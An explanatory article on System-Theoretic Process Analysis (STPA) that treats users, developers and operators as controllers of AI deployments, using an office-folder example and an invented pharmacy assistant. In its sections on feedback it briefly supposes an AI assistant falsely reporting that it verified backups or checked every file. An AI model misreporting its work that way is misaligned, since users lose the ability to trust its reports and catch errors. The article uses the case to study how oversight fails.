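# Users as Controllers in STPA Models of AI Deployments

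## How STPA describes a system: losses, hazards and control loops

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that engineers use to work out how a system could cause harm, preferably before it is built. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set it out in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), and the usual manual is the *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018). Engineers in aviation, defence and the car industry use it widely. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports that specialists from five aviation bodies, including the US Federal Aviation Administration, thought their organisations would benefit from adopting it.

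An STPA model describes machinery, software, people and organisations in the same terms. Each may make decisions, send commands and get information back. This makes STPA a candidate for modelling AI services, where the company that trains the AI model, the organisation that offers it to the public and the person typing the instructions all influence what happens.

### Safety as a control problem

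STPA is based on a theory of how accidents happen, which Leveson calls STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). STAMP was meant to extend an older view that treats an accident as a chain of failures. Tools such as fault tree analysis, in which engineers reason backwards from an accident to the failures that could produce it, take this older view. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a tank in which moisture corrodes and weakens the metal until the tank bursts under its operating pressure and fragments injure people nearby. A barrier anywhere along the chain prevents the injury, and if engineers know how often each link fails, they can calculate how likely the accident is.

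The arithmetic works only if the parts fail independently and behave in the finished system as they did on the test bench. That is close enough to true for valves and relays. Software is different because it does not wear out. According to *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026), most losses that involve software now come from errors in the requirements, where the program does what its developers intended but that behaviour is dangerous in the system where it runs.

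The handbook's clearest case is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost on 3 December 1999. The lander had to shut down its descent engines as soon as it touched the ground, which it detected with very sensitive sensors on its legs. But the legs unfolded during the descent, and the jolt produced false signals. Engineers knew that sensors of this kind do that, but nobody had put it in the software requirements. Leveson and Thomas suggest this may have been because the software was not supposed to be running at that stage. The software engineers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. The program registered a landing and cut the engines about 40 metres up. The lander crashed at about 50 miles per hour, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Panel Faults NASA’s Mars Missions*.

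According to Leveson and Thomas, no component failed. The sensors produced noise normal for their type, the software followed its requirements, and the engines stopped on command.

The cause of the loss is a little less certain than the handbook suggests, because the lander sent no data during its descent. The *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), written for JPL, which managed the mission, gives early engine shutdown as the "probable cause" but says other causes remain possible. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) goes somewhat further, concluding that if the lander got as far as firing its descent engines, they almost certainly shut down too soon.

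The danger could also be identified with older tools. Before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior JPL experts had drawn up a fault tree that included a premature touchdown signal. The contractor's description of the software and its testing reassured them. But NASA's team found that the contractor had run the system test with incorrectly wired sensors, so the false signals never appeared, and that nobody repeated the test with the wiring corrected. The lander is good evidence that a spacecraft can crash with every part working, but weaker evidence that an analysis based on failures is bound to miss such a danger, because the experts found it with this one and then accepted a wrong reassurance.

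In STAMP, the missing element was control. Safety is a property of the whole system and arises from how its parts interact, so somebody or something has to keep those interactions within limits, which Leveson calls safety constraints. For the lander, one constraint would have been that the engines must keep running until the lander is on the ground. A loss happens when the parts interact in a way that breaks a constraint nothing in the system enforces. Broken parts still matter, but they are only one of several ways a constraint can be violated.

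Leveson and Thomas use air traffic to illustrate control. If every airline chose the timetable that suited it best, many aircraft might try to land at Chicago at five in the afternoon, though every crew was flying well. Air traffic control exists to keep them apart. Leveson and Thomas also count interlocks, backup parts, training, procedures, insurance and law as controls. So for Leveson, risk depends on how strongly the controls enforce the constraints, whereas older tools multiply the probability of a failure by its severity.

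### Losses, hazards and constraints

STPA is a method based on the theory STAMP. It has four steps: defining the losses, hazards and constraints; drawing the control structure; identifying the unsafe control actions; and writing the loss scenarios. The handbook illustrates all four with one example, the wheel brakes of an airliner and the computer that controls them.

A loss is any outcome that the system's stakeholders find unacceptable. Death and injury usually come first, but losses can include many other outcomes. In *Introduction to STPA*, Thomas (2020) counts both unrelieved pain and leaked patient records as losses for a pump that hospital patients use to give themselves painkillers. The airliner's losses include injury to people, damage to the aircraft and dissatisfied customers.

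A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are at their worst. The reason for separating the two is practical. When a nuclear plant releases radioactive material, whether anyone dies depends partly on the wind and on where the nearest town lies. The plant's engineers can do nothing about the wind. They can do something about the release, so the release is the hazard. (The analyst draws the system's boundary on the same principle, around the parts over which its designers have some control.)

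The most important hazard in the braking example is H-4, "Aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground". It deliberately names no component. "Brake failure" would be a poor entry because it is only one cause, and an analyst who listed it at this stage could easily overlook collisions in which the brakes work. "Aircraft in flight" would also be a poor entry because, although flight can end in a loss, the aircraft is meant to fly. Leveson and Thomas also warn against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, since the list is supposed to specify what unsafe means.

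The analyst derives a system-level constraint by inverting a hazard. Hazard H-4 is that an aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground, so the constraint is that an aircraft on the ground must always keep a safe distance from them. A further constraint can cover what must happen if a hazard occurs anyway. For example, if two aircraft in the air get too close, the system must detect this and keep them from colliding. The constraints leave out how to achieve these results, because naming a particular device this early might rule out a better one.

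On a large project the analyst can then split a hazard into sub-hazards by asking what has to be under control to prevent it. On the ground that means slowing down, speeding up and steering. Three of the resulting sub-hazards come up again below:

- H-4.1: the aircraft slows down too little after landing, during an abandoned takeoff or while taxiing.
- H-4.3: the aircraft slows down during takeoff after V1, the speed beyond which the crew has to carry on and take off.
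- H-4.6: the aircraft speeds up too little during takeoff.

### The control structure

The next step is to draw a diagram made up of control loops. In each loop, a controller acts on something and receives feedback about the result. In the airliner, the controller nearest the brakes is a computer called the Brake System Control Unit (BSCU), which includes an automatic braking function called Autobrake.

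| Element | What it is | In the braking example |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Whatever makes decisions and gives commands to meet a goal | The BSCU |
| Control algorithm | The way the controller chooses its commands | Brake once the aircraft has landed |
| Process model | The controller's beliefs about what it controls and the surroundings | The aircraft has landed; the wheels are skidding |
| Control action | A command from the controller | Brake |
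| Controlled process | Whatever the controller acts on | The wheel brakes |
| Feedback | Information that returns to the controller | Wheel speed; weight on the wheels |

Writers on STPA attribute "beliefs" to computers as well as to pilots. A person's beliefs are a mental model, while a computer's are the stored values that its program uses to select a command. STPA introduces sensors and actuators only in its last step. Sensors measure the process, and actuators, such as hydraulic valves, carry out the command.

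Control loops can be stacked. The flight crew sits above the BSCU, arms it, monitors it and can switch it off, so the BSCU is both a controller of the brakes and a process that the crew controls. In the diagram, authority runs downward and feedback runs upward. A downward arrow shows only that a command can be sent, not that it will be sent at the right moment or obeyed. Leveson and Thomas add that disobeying a command is sometimes the safe course, and they leave it to the later steps to work out when things go wrong.

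After identifying the controllers, the analyst divides the constraints among them as responsibilities. The BSCU must brake automatically on landing or when the crew abandons a takeoff, and pulse the brakes in a skid. The crew decides when braking is needed. If the BSCU malfunctions, the crew must notice, disable the BSCU and brake by hand.

Each responsibility then determines what information the controller needs. To pulse the brakes in a skid, the BSCU needs "the aircraft is skidding" in its process model, so it needs the speed of the wheels. The crew can take over from a faulty BSCU only if something in the cockpit shows the fault. Tracing each responsibility back to the process model and feedback it requires often reveals a controller that lacks the information to determine when to act.

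A small gap in feedback kept breaking the brake pedals of a flight simulator at the University of Graz in Austria, although the pedals were the same certified parts as in the real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop, much as a car does, but the simulator's software left that movement out. Without it, the pilots pressed the pedals harder and longer than they needed to.

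### Unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action (UCA) is a command that, in a particular context and a worst-case environment, will lead to a hazard. Not giving a command can also be a UCA. The analyst checks every command in the diagram for four ways it could be unsafe. The examples below, adapted from the handbook, cover Autobrake's Brake command and the crew's command to switch off the BSCU.

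| Type | Autobrake: Brake | Flight crew: switch off the BSCU |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | No braking after landing, although the crew has armed the system | The crew leaves the BSCU on while the brakes behave abnormally |
| Provided | Braking during a normal takeoff | The crew switches it off when the aircraft needs anti-skid and the brakes are working normally |
| Wrong time or order | Braking starts too late after touchdown | The crew switches it off before automatic braking has finished |
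| Wrong duration | Braking stops before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed | Does not apply: the command has no duration |

Leveson and Thomas call these four categories "provably complete". They give no proof beside the claim, but the reasoning is simple. A controller either gives a command or does not. If it does, the command may be wrong for the situation, start at the wrong moment, or last too long or stop too soon. Commands with the wrong content belong under "provided". For example, Autobrake may brake too weakly after landing, or brake harder on one side and make the aircraft swerve. Only the categories are complete, so an analyst can go through all four and still fail to think of the context in which a command is dangerous.

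A UCA has a strict written form with five parts. In the handbook's UCA-2, for example, Autobrake applies the brakes during a normal takeoff. The source is BSCU Autobrake, the type is "provides", the control action is the Brake command, and the context is a normal takeoff. The fifth part, at the end, is a pair of codes, H-4.3 and H-4.6, that link the UCA to the hazards it can lead to.

The context is the hardest part of a UCA to get right. Engineers would have left out any command that was dangerous in every situation, so the UCA has to state when the command is dangerous. It also has to describe the true state of the world. "Autobrake brakes during a normal takeoff" is correct, but "Autobrake brakes when it wrongly believes the aircraft is landing" is a mistake, because the false belief is only one possible cause of the braking. An analyst who includes it has settled on a cause before looking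 for others.

Inverting an unsafe control action (UCA) gives a constraint, just as inverting a hazard did. UCA-2 becomes the controller constraint C-2: "BSCU Autobrake must not provide Brake control action during a normal takeoff". The constraint on the whole aircraft has now become a rule that a programmer can write into one computer and a tester can check.

STPA is a worst-case method, so Leveson and Thomas keep UCA-2 on the list even though braking during takeoff need not end badly. The crew may notice at once, switch off the BSCU and take off safely, but they might also react too late, with a tailwind, just after V1. Safeguards are not a reason to drop UCA-2 either. An airliner may well have a separate braking system that bypasses the BSCU, but that backup may not work when needed, and no engineer would deliberately let the BSCU misbehave just because a backup exists.

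The analyst therefore assigns no probabilities, which departs from established practice. For this same example, Leveson and Thomas quote an aviation standard that requires an aircraft to lose all wheel braking, on landing or in an abandoned takeoff, less than once in two million flights. They argue that this made sense when brakes consisted almost entirely of hardware with known failure rates. With software in the system, nobody can show that the brakes meet the figure. Estimates for hardware can also be badly wrong. One manufacturer calculated that the cells in an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

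STPA does not estimate probabilities, so an engineer with fifty scenarios and the money to address ten cannot use it to find out which are likely. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by the losses they trace back to, which accounts for severity but not likelihood. They accept this because they have seen teams on real projects dismiss hazards early on as "marginal" or extremely unlikely when the causes were reasonable, and because people are poor judges of how often rare things happen.

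### Loss scenarios

The last step is to identify loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might give an unsafe command or why a safe command might not have its intended effect.

An unsafe command can come from a controller that has physically failed, a flawed control algorithm, an unsafe instruction by another controller, or a process model that does not match reality. If Autobrake does not brake after landing, for example, the BSCU may have lost power, or its process model may be wrong. During anti-skid braking, the measured wheel speed can drop to zero for a moment, and the BSCU may then register that the aircraft has already stopped. The same kinds of cause apply to the crew. If the pilots leave a faulty BSCU switched on despite a warning, the reason may be that their written procedures never mentioned switching it off.

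The analyst also looks for the cause of a false belief. For example, the BSCU may treat the aircraft as still in the air because it has received no touchdown signal. The signal may be missing because the wheels are sliding over a wet runway without turning properly, or because a filter is delaying the wheel-speed signal. The sensors may also give conflicting readings in a crosswind landing, or one may have broken. Only the broken sensor would count as a failure in the older sense.

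The aircraft may not slow down even when the BSCU correctly orders the brakes on. A hydraulic pump may have failed, someone may have earlier put the system into an alternate mode that bypasses the BSCU, or the brakes may grip while the tyres slide on the water. To cover security as well as accidents, the analyst also asks at each point whether an adversary could cause the same thing, for example by faking the wheel-speed signal.

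Leveson and Thomas warn against reducing loss scenarios to a list of faults such as "sensor failure" and "loss of power". A list hides how causes combine, and older methods tend to miss these combinations. Engineers can use scenarios written as stories to develop new requirements, tests, procedures and training, and they can trace each scenario through its hazard to a loss that stakeholders want to avoid.

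A Tupolev airliner had a similar problem with its touchdown signal in Moscow in 2012. The aircraft landed softly in a crosswind, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not trigger, so its software kept the thrust reversers locked. Thrust reversers direct the engines' thrust forward to slow an aircraft on the runway, and the lock stops a pilot from opening them in flight. The pilots expected the reversers to open as usual, and with little runway left they called for high engine power to stop sooner. Because the reversers were still locked, the engines pushed the aircraft forward, off the runway and into a highway embankment.

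## What it means to treat a person as a controller

The Tupolev's pilots called for high engine power because they expected the thrust reversers to open as usual. An STPA analyst uses the same control loop to describe their mistake and a mistake by the braking computer. Leveson and Thomas treat people "in the same way as other types of system components" when they search for unsafe commands, and consider what is specific to people only later, when they look for causes.

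### A person in the control loop

When the controller is a person, their mental model takes the place of the process model, and their decision-making takes the place of the control algorithm. Training, written procedures and experience shape their decisions. Feedback reaches them through displays, warnings and messages, and through direct observation. For example, a pilot may move the controls before a flight and watch whether the ailerons go the right way. The control actions are whatever the person can do to the system, such as pressing a pedal or, with an AI service, typing an instruction or clicking "approve".

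*A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) replaces "algorithm" with "decision-making process" for human controllers because people don't work from fixed algorithms. An analyst who forgets this may assume that a person will do the same thing every time the same light comes on.

A person who supervises automation also needs several mental models. Leveson and Thomas list models of the automation, the process it controls, the surroundings and any other controllers. On Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, a probe iced over and the autopilot lost its airspeed reading, so it shut off. The fly-by-wire system kept running, but in a mode that no longer protected the aircraft against a stall. A pilot in that position could understand the weather and the aircraft well and still be wrong about what the automation would prevent.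 Leveson and Thomas call this kind of error mode confusion.

An AI user needs the same four kinds of knowledge. Suppose an office manager asks an AI assistant to clear old files out of a shared folder, and the assistant asks for approval before it deletes anything. To answer safely, the manager has to know roughly what the assistant can and can't check, what is in the folder, how long the law requires the firm to keep its invoices, and whether a colleague is still using any of the files.

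### Why STPA gives human error no probability

Older methods often treat a person as a component with a failure rate. In human reliability analysis, which the nuclear and chemical industries use, an analyst breaks a job into steps, lists the possible errors at each one and estimates how often each will happen. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems* (Harrington, 2025) reports that these figures usually come from expert judgement. Many industries, including rail, aviation and medical devices, require a numerical estimate of risk, and this method lets analysts include human error in it.

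Leveson and Thomas object that such a calculation only works for statistically random events, and that human behaviour is not random in this way. Harrington says this is because people's decisions depend on the situation they are in. Most crews will leave a faulty brake computer on if the cockpit procedure never mentions switching it off, but hardly any will if they have a clear procedure and a clear warning light. An average of the two rates would be wrong for both cockpits and would not help an engineer decide what to change.

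The objection is stronger against a single fixed rate than against numbers in general. Human reliability analysts adjust their estimates for stress, training and poor displays. For a routine step that people repeat thousands of times, such as copying a number from a screen, a measured error rate may predict future errors quite well. Harrington accepts that breaking a job into steps works best for repetitive tasks. She objects that managers' work rarely has such steps, and much the same is true of what people do with a general-purpose AI assistant.

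In Leveson's view, an operator's error is often a product of the system's design. Pilots kept breaking the brake pedals in the Graz flight simulator, which lacked the dip of the nose that tells a pilot the aircraft has stopped. The university could have punished the pilots, retrained them or bought stronger pedals, but none of these would have restored the missing cue.

Thomas (2018) describes a "monostable" gear shifter, a lever that springs back to the same position after every use, so its position does not show which gear the car is in. The US road safety regulator found that it "is not intuitive and provides poor tactile and visual feedback". A driver who gets out wrongly believing the car is in Park can leave it free to roll away. Audi used a similar design in its A8, but its software sets the parking brake if the driver gets out, which keeps the car from rolling away after the same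 mistake.

Organisations contribute to errors too. In 2017 a nurse in a Tennessee hospital gave a patient vecuronium, a drug that causes paralysis, instead of the sedative Versed, and the patient died. The unit was short of staff, and the nurse was a "floater" who moved between departments and had little experience of radiology. Harrington points out that the hospital's drug cabinet had been analysed for hazards and the nurse had years of training, but the conditions in which the nurse used the cabinet had received far less attention. Prosecutors charged the nurse, while the managers who had arranged the staffing did not face the same scrutiny.

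She also cites a review of accident analyses that used HFACS, a common scheme for classifying human error. The analysts attributed 80% of the incidents mainly to unsafe acts or the conditions that led directly to them, although HFACS also has categories for supervision and the organisation.

Leveson and Thomas define lost situation awareness as a mismatch between a person's mental model and the real state of things. In *Pilot error versus sociotechnical systems failure*, Salmon, Walker and Stanton (2016) go further. They conclude that the crew, the cockpit and the aircraft's systems on Air France 447 lost situation awareness together, so it is a mistake to place the loss in the pilots' heads alone. An analyst can reconcile the two accounts by recording each controller's flawed process model and the feedback that failed to correct it, but this takes more work than writing "pilot lost situation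 awareness".

Leveson's argument is weaker when people intend harm. Someone who asks an AI service to help with a fraud may understand the system perfectly, and better feedback will not change the request. An analyst has to attribute that unsafe command to the person's goals.

### Switching off the brake computer

The crew's command to switch off the Brake System Control Unit (BSCU) can be unsafe in two ways. The crew may leave a faulty unit on, or switch off a healthy one that the aircraft still needs. If the crew leaves the unit off for too long, Leveson and Thomas record this under the separate command to switch it on, as a command given late or not at all.

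Inverting the two errors gives two rules. The crew must switch the BSCU off when the brakes malfunction, and must not switch it off when the brakes work normally and the aircraft needs anti-skid. A pilot can follow both only by telling a fault from normal operation, which may be difficult. If the pulsing of the anti-skid feels like a malfunction, a pilot who tries to follow the first rule will break the second.

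As with Autobrake, the false belief belongs in the loss scenario, not in the unsafe control action (UCA). The rule matters more with people because it is tempting to explain their actions by a false belief. A UCA that reads "The crew leaves the BSCU on because it wrongly thinks the brakes are fine" would exclude a crew that saw the fault light but had no procedure for it, and two pilots who each thought the other had already switched the unit off.

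Including a belief would also make the constraint impossible to follow. The faulty version would require the crew not to leave the BSCU on while wrongly thinking the brakes are fine, but people with a false belief don't know that it is false. The correct constraint is that the crew must switch the BSCU off when the brakes behave abnormally. A designer can support this with a warning light, and an investigator can check a flight recording to see whether the crew complied.

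A correctly written UCA for the office manager would be "User approves the deletion when the folder holds the only copy of current invoices". The manager probably thinks the folder holds only old duplicates. The analyst has to find out where that belief could have come from.

### Four routes to a false belief

Leveson and Thomas give four ways a process model can come to differ from reality. In the table, each leads the manager to the same false belief and the same click.

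| Problem with the feedback | How the manager comes to approve the deletion |
|---|---|
| It is incorrect | The assistant reports that every file has a backup, but it checked only half of them |
| It is correct, but the person misreads or ignores it | The assistant lists the current invoices among the files to delete, and the manager skims past them or takes "archived" to mean "backed up" |
| It comes late or never arrives | The warning about missing backups appears after the manager has clicked "approve" |
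| It does not exist | The approval screen shows how many files will go and nothing about backups |

Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to explain why a process model is flawed, because the phrase "flawed process model" alone doesn't identify anything to fix. For example, a clearer list of files would help a manager who skims, but it wouldn't stop an assistant from reporting checks it never made.

Misreading and ignoring are the causes that look most like the user's own fault. Leveson and Thomas offer ordinary explanations for them: the person is busy with another task, or has become less alert after watching something that is rarely wrong. Harrington adds a case that could also describe AI users, in which someone whose job is to check a piece of information hardly ever finds an error and begins to skip the check to save time.

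People also revise their beliefs without feedback. After giving a command, they tend to assume that the system has carried it out. Software can contain the same assumption, but engineers can inspect a program for it, and Leveson and Thomas note that it is harder to rule out in a person.

A command can take effect long after the situation has changed. On one military aircraft, a maintenance worker engaged a mechanical lock to stop the bomb-bay door from closing while he worked in its path. People in the cockpit then commanded the door to close, but the lock held it open. When the worker released the lock several hours later, the door closed in response to the old command and killed him. An AI assistant that finds a file locked and tries again overnight could create a similar problem, because the manager approved the folder as it was in the afternoon and a colleague may have saved new work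 in it by midnight.

### Looking inside the human controller

The basic control loop gives an analyst little help in explaining why a person misses a warning or makes a bad choice. From 2010, several of Leveson's students at MIT tried to fill this gap. Margaret Stringfellow's 2010 doctoral thesis on human and organisational factors in accidents gave analysts a set of guidewords to help them find causes.

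Thornberry's *Extending the human controller methodology in Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* (2014) added two categories of cause, for a total of five. One is flawed detection and interpretation of feedback, and the other is "inappropriate affordance of action". An affordance, a term from ecological psychology, is an action that an object or situation seems to invite. For example, a large "approve all" button invites a user to approve everything, regardless of the small print beside it. Thornberry applied the new categories to an existing STPA analysis of the In-Trail Procedure, a proposed air traffic manoeuvre, and found further causes and new UCAs.

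Montes (2016), in *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing*, used the same manoeuvre as an example. Montes, a US Air Force officer, was interested in the testing stage, when a design is first used in real operation. His version separates whether information is available from whether the controller detects it, then covers the process model, the control algorithm and the generation of the action. Around these he places human engineering considerations and outside influences, such as the organisation. The distinction between available and detected information is useful for AI services, because few users notice a warning in the ninth paragraph of an answer, even though it is available to all of them.

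In *Engineering for humans* (2017), France thought that none of the earlier attempts had become a widely accepted, easy-to-use method. She wanted one that industry would adopt, that human factors experts could use to talk to other engineers, and that would explain why an unsafe action may look appropriate to the person at the time.

Her model has three main parts. She and engineers from General Motors applied it to an automated parking system. *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* (Green, Vernacchia and colleagues, 2016) starts from the unsafe control action in which the driver does not brake when the car is parking itself and the computer doesn't react to an obstacle.

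France divides the first part of the model, the process model, into beliefs about the state of the process, about how the process behaves, and about the environment. A driver may think the parking system is on when it is off, which is a mistake about its state, or wrongly expect it to brake by itself, which is a mistake about its behaviour. A driver can also be wrong about the environment, either by missing an obstacle or by seeing it and not realising that the car is heading for it.

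Not knowing is a separate case. A driver who realizes they don't know whether a pedestrian is behind the car may stop to look, while one who feels sure nobody is there has no reason to.

The second part is the update, which is how the driver came to hold the belief. The parking system may have switched itself off without the driver noticing, or the driver may have noticed the change but not understood it. These problems need different fixes, since a louder chime might solve the first but would not help with the second.

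The last part is the choice of action, where the analyst assumes that every belief is correct. The driver knows that the system is on, that it has not reacted yet and that there is an obstacle in the way, and still does not brake. The driver may not know that the brake pedal works while the system is on, may be trying to switch the system off instead, or may be giving it another moment to act. Other goals can also matter. An analyst who considered only the four feedback problems would miss all of these explanations.

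*Engineering for Humans* (France and Thomas, 2017) applies the extension to the Air France 447 accident, examining how the pilots controlled the aircraft's pitch during the stall.

### Parking at four levels of automation

Green and colleagues also used the method to compare four designs of the parking system, each more automated than the last. The designs are numbered on the automation scale of SAE, a standards body for engineers, and 2a and 2b are both level 2. Green and colleagues report the total UCAs for each design and the number that neighbouring designs share. The last two columns are calculated from those figures by subtraction.

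| Level | What the computer takes on | Computer UCAs | Driver UCAs | Kept from the level before | Gone | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steering | 5 | 42 | – | – | – |
| 2a | Braking as well | 13 | 41 | 35 | 7 | 6 |
| 2b | Gear shifting and acceleration as well | 28 | 38 | 30 | 11 | 8 |
| 3 | Detecting obstacles and responding to them as well | 28 | 44 | 32 | 6 | 12 |

The number of unsafe control actions (UCAs) for the driver changes little from level to level. The driver has more of them at level 3, where the computer performs every part of the manoeuvre, than at level 1. Each design keeps all the computer's UCAs from the previous design and adds more, while some of the driver's UCAs disappear at every step and others replace them.

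The comparison gives totals but doesn't list which UCAs are added or removed, though the division of work suggests how they change. At level 1 the driver does all the braking, so failing to brake for an obstacle is a failure in the driver's own task. Once the computer brakes, the same omission becomes a failure to intervene when the computer doesn't brake. If the analysts rewrote the UCA for this new context, it would count as one removed and one added.

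In the step from 2b to 3, the computer gains no UCAs, probably because watching for obstacles adds no new command to steering, braking, shifting and accelerating. The driver gains twelve, more than at either earlier step, apparently because handing over the job of watching creates new situations in which the driver has to intervene.

A count of UCAs does not measure risk, because one UCA may lead to a scraped bumper and another to a dead pedestrian, and analysts who split contexts more finely will get longer lists. These figures also come from one team that reasoned about one product and did not observe drivers parking. They do show that an analyst cannot update the old list just by deleting the entries for tasks the computer now performs. The same would apply to an AI assistant that used to draft emails and can now send them.

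*A Hazard Analysis Approach for Automated Driving Shared Control* (2024) criticizes France's approach for placing the person at the top of the control structure. That placement suits an operator who supervises an industrial plant, but a driver with lane-keeping assistance shares the steering with the car. The criticism also matters for AI, because somebody who edits a document while an AI assistant rewrites it is closer to the driver than to the plant operator. But a user who approves a deletion is supervising, so the same person can be in both positions within an afternoon.

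Harrington extended France's work to managers and organisations, and tried it on the US system for home laboratory tests. Few engineers have studied human factors (she counts 15 US universities with a registered undergraduate degree in it), so she wrote templates that prompt analysts without that training for possible causes. Her model of a person also replaces the controller's "current state" with a current goal. A vending machine responds to the same button differently depending on its state, such as whether somebody has paid. Two doctors with the same test results may choose different treatments because their goals differ, for example if one wants to save money.

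### When the controller is an ordinary AI user

When people have no procedures to follow, an analyst relies more on their goals to explain their behaviour. A flight crew has training, checklists and experience, and an analyst can use all three to predict what it will do. The driver in the parking study has a licence and perhaps a manual. A member of the public with an AI assistant may have only a goal in using it.

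Experience also affects how much a person can take in. In Harrington's example, several alarms go off around a patient at once. An experienced nurse recognises the combination and has attention left to think about what will happen next, while a new nurse needs most of their attention to take in the alarms. Someone reading an AI answer about an unfamiliar tax rule is in the new nurse's position, and may never see that rule again.

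Unsafe control actions (UCAs) need little change when the controller is a user instead of a trained operator, because they describe the actual situation rather than the person. Deleting the only copy of the invoices is unsafe no matter who approves it. Causes and remedies are harder to handle. An airline can add an item to a checklist and test its pilots on it, but nobody can do that for the public, so a constraint such as "the user must check the backups" may depend only on the hope that users will comply.

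The control relationship is less clear than in a cockpit. Leveson and Thomas write that a controller typically has better information or ability than the system it supervises, and can judge that system's performance. But people often use an AI service because they expect it to know more than they do. They keep the authority to accept or reject its answers even though they can't assess them.

Aviation has a partial precedent in TCAS, the system that warns pilots of an imminent collision and tells them whether to climb or descend. Pilots have to follow its instructions, so Leveson and Thomas accept that in some respects TCAS controls the pilots, although the pilots can adjust its settings. A chatbot that gives step-by-step instructions for rewiring a socket has a similar influence on the person doing the work. But no rule requires that person to follow the instructions, and nobody has certified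 them.

Feedback in fluent language is a bigger departure. A wheel-speed reading comes from a sensor that measures the wheel. When an AI assistant says it has checked every file, that report comes from the system the user is trying to supervise, which may say so without having checked any of them. The office manager can at least open the folder and look, as a chemical plant operator can walk over to a valve, but someone who has asked about a drug interaction may have nothing comparable to inspect.

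One of Harrington's templates describes a person who takes an input as a direct sign of the system's condition when it measures something else. Readers may make this mistake with good prose by taking a confident, well-organised answer as a sign of accuracy, and experiments have measured how often users misjudge AI answers. Leveson and Thomas warn that automation in general can fail so gracefully that the person notices only late in the process. They also warn that people are easily confused by automation that is nondeterministic, or that behaves differently in a few special cases. Many AI assistants can give different answers to the same question, and a wrong answer may read as smoothly as a right one.

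An analyst can go through the fixed set of controls in a cockpit and ask when each would be unsafe, but cannot list everything a user might type to an AI system. The kinds of error also differ. A braking command can be too weak or act too much on one side, but those faults don't apply to an instruction like "tidy up this folder", which the AI system may interpret differently from how the user meant it.

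Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to begin with broad actions, such as making an aircraft climb, and to leave the individual levers and switches until later. For an AI user, the broad actions might be setting a task, granting access to files or accounts, approving a step and acting on an answer. An analyst can check each of these for the four types of unsafe control action without predicting the user's words.

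## Developers, operators and users in one control structure

Users who give an AI system a task or approve one of its steps usually share control of it with the developer that trained the model and the operator that runs the service. STPA puts all three in one diagram, which lets an analyst ask which of them can prevent each hazard.

### An invented pharmacy assistant

Suppose a pharmacy chain offers its customers an AI assistant. Customers sign in, ask about their medicines in their own words, and have the assistant submit repeat orders. The chain built the assistant on a general-purpose model and pays another company for access to that model. That company is the developer, the chain is the operator, the customer is the user, and the assistant is the AI system. An older program, the ordering system, stores prescriptions and sends dispatch instructions to the dispensary.

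The chain wants to prevent two losses:

- L-1: a customer dies or falls ill because of a medicine, or for lack of one.
- L-2: a customer's health information reaches someone who has no right to it.

Three hazards can lead to them:

- H-1: a customer takes too much of a medicine, or takes medicines together that react badly (L-1).
- H-2: a customer runs out of a medicine that they need to take regularly (L-1).
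- H-3: someone without the customer's permission can see which medicines they take (L-2).

Inverting the hazards gives three system-level constraints. Customers must not take too much of a medicine or combine medicines that react badly (SC-1). They must receive a new supply before the old one runs out (SC-2). Without a customer's permission, nobody may see which medicines that customer takes (SC-3).

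Refusing an order at the pharmacy can save one customer from an overdose but leave another without tablets. Leveson describes a similar conflict on a train, where the doors must stay closed away from a platform but must open between stations in an emergency evacuation. Designers have to reconcile such constraints. In the pharmacy, the outcome depends largely on who decides about an unusual order and what they know at the time.

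Each row of the control structure is one control loop:

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Operator | Grants or suspends access to the model; sets rules for its use | Usage figures; incident reports |
| Developer | AI system | Trains and updates the model; builds in limits on its behaviour | Test results |
| Operator | User | Opens, limits or suspends accounts; sets terms; gives guidance | Complaints; account activity |
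| Operator | AI system | Writes standing instructions; connects data and tools; switches the assistant off | Conversation records; error alerts |
| Operator | Ordering system | Sets limits on quantities and dates; approves or stops an order | Order records; alerts about refused orders |
| User | AI system | Asks a question; requests an order; confirms or cancels it | Answers; order summaries; confirmations |
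| AI system | Ordering system | Submits, changes or cancels an order | Prescription details; date of the last order; acceptance or refusal |
| Ordering system | Supply of medicines | Releases a pack or holds it back | Stock levels; dispatch records |
| User | Use of medicines | Takes, skips or stops a medicine | Labels; tablets left; symptoms |

The operator here is a group that includes managers, programmers and pharmacists. Leveson and Thomas likewise start by treating two or three pilots as one "flight crew". An analyst can split such a group once the differences between its members matter.

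The assistant is both a controller and something that people control. A customer who types "I need more of my blood pressure tablets" is controlling the assistant. The assistant then controls the ordering system by working out which prescription the customer means, asking for confirmation and submitting the order. The assistant's process model includes who has signed in, which medicine they mean and when they last ordered it. If the customer takes two blood pressure medicines and the assistant picks the wrong one, the assistant has given an unsafe command, although the customer's request was reasonable.

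The airliner's brake computer has the same double role, but it has much less to interpret in the crew's commands than the assistant has in the customer's sentence.

Doshi, Kang and Hong (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, propose using STPA on AI systems that operate other software. They turn the resulting safety requirements into rules that other software can enforce, covering where data may flow and in what order the AI system may use its tools. In the pharmacy, one rule might block any order that the assistant submits before checking the date of the last one. Another might keep one customer's record out of another customer's conversation. They also aim to rely less on users' confirmation, which gives little protection if the customer can't tell that the assistant has picked the wrong tablets.

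The assistant also influences the customer, but influence alone does not make it the customer's controller. Leveson and Thomas point out that when pilots declare an emergency, air traffic control has to respond, yet the pilots have no authority over air traffic control. Likewise, the assistant's request for confirmation prompts a click, but the customer is free to refuse, so the request counts as feedback.

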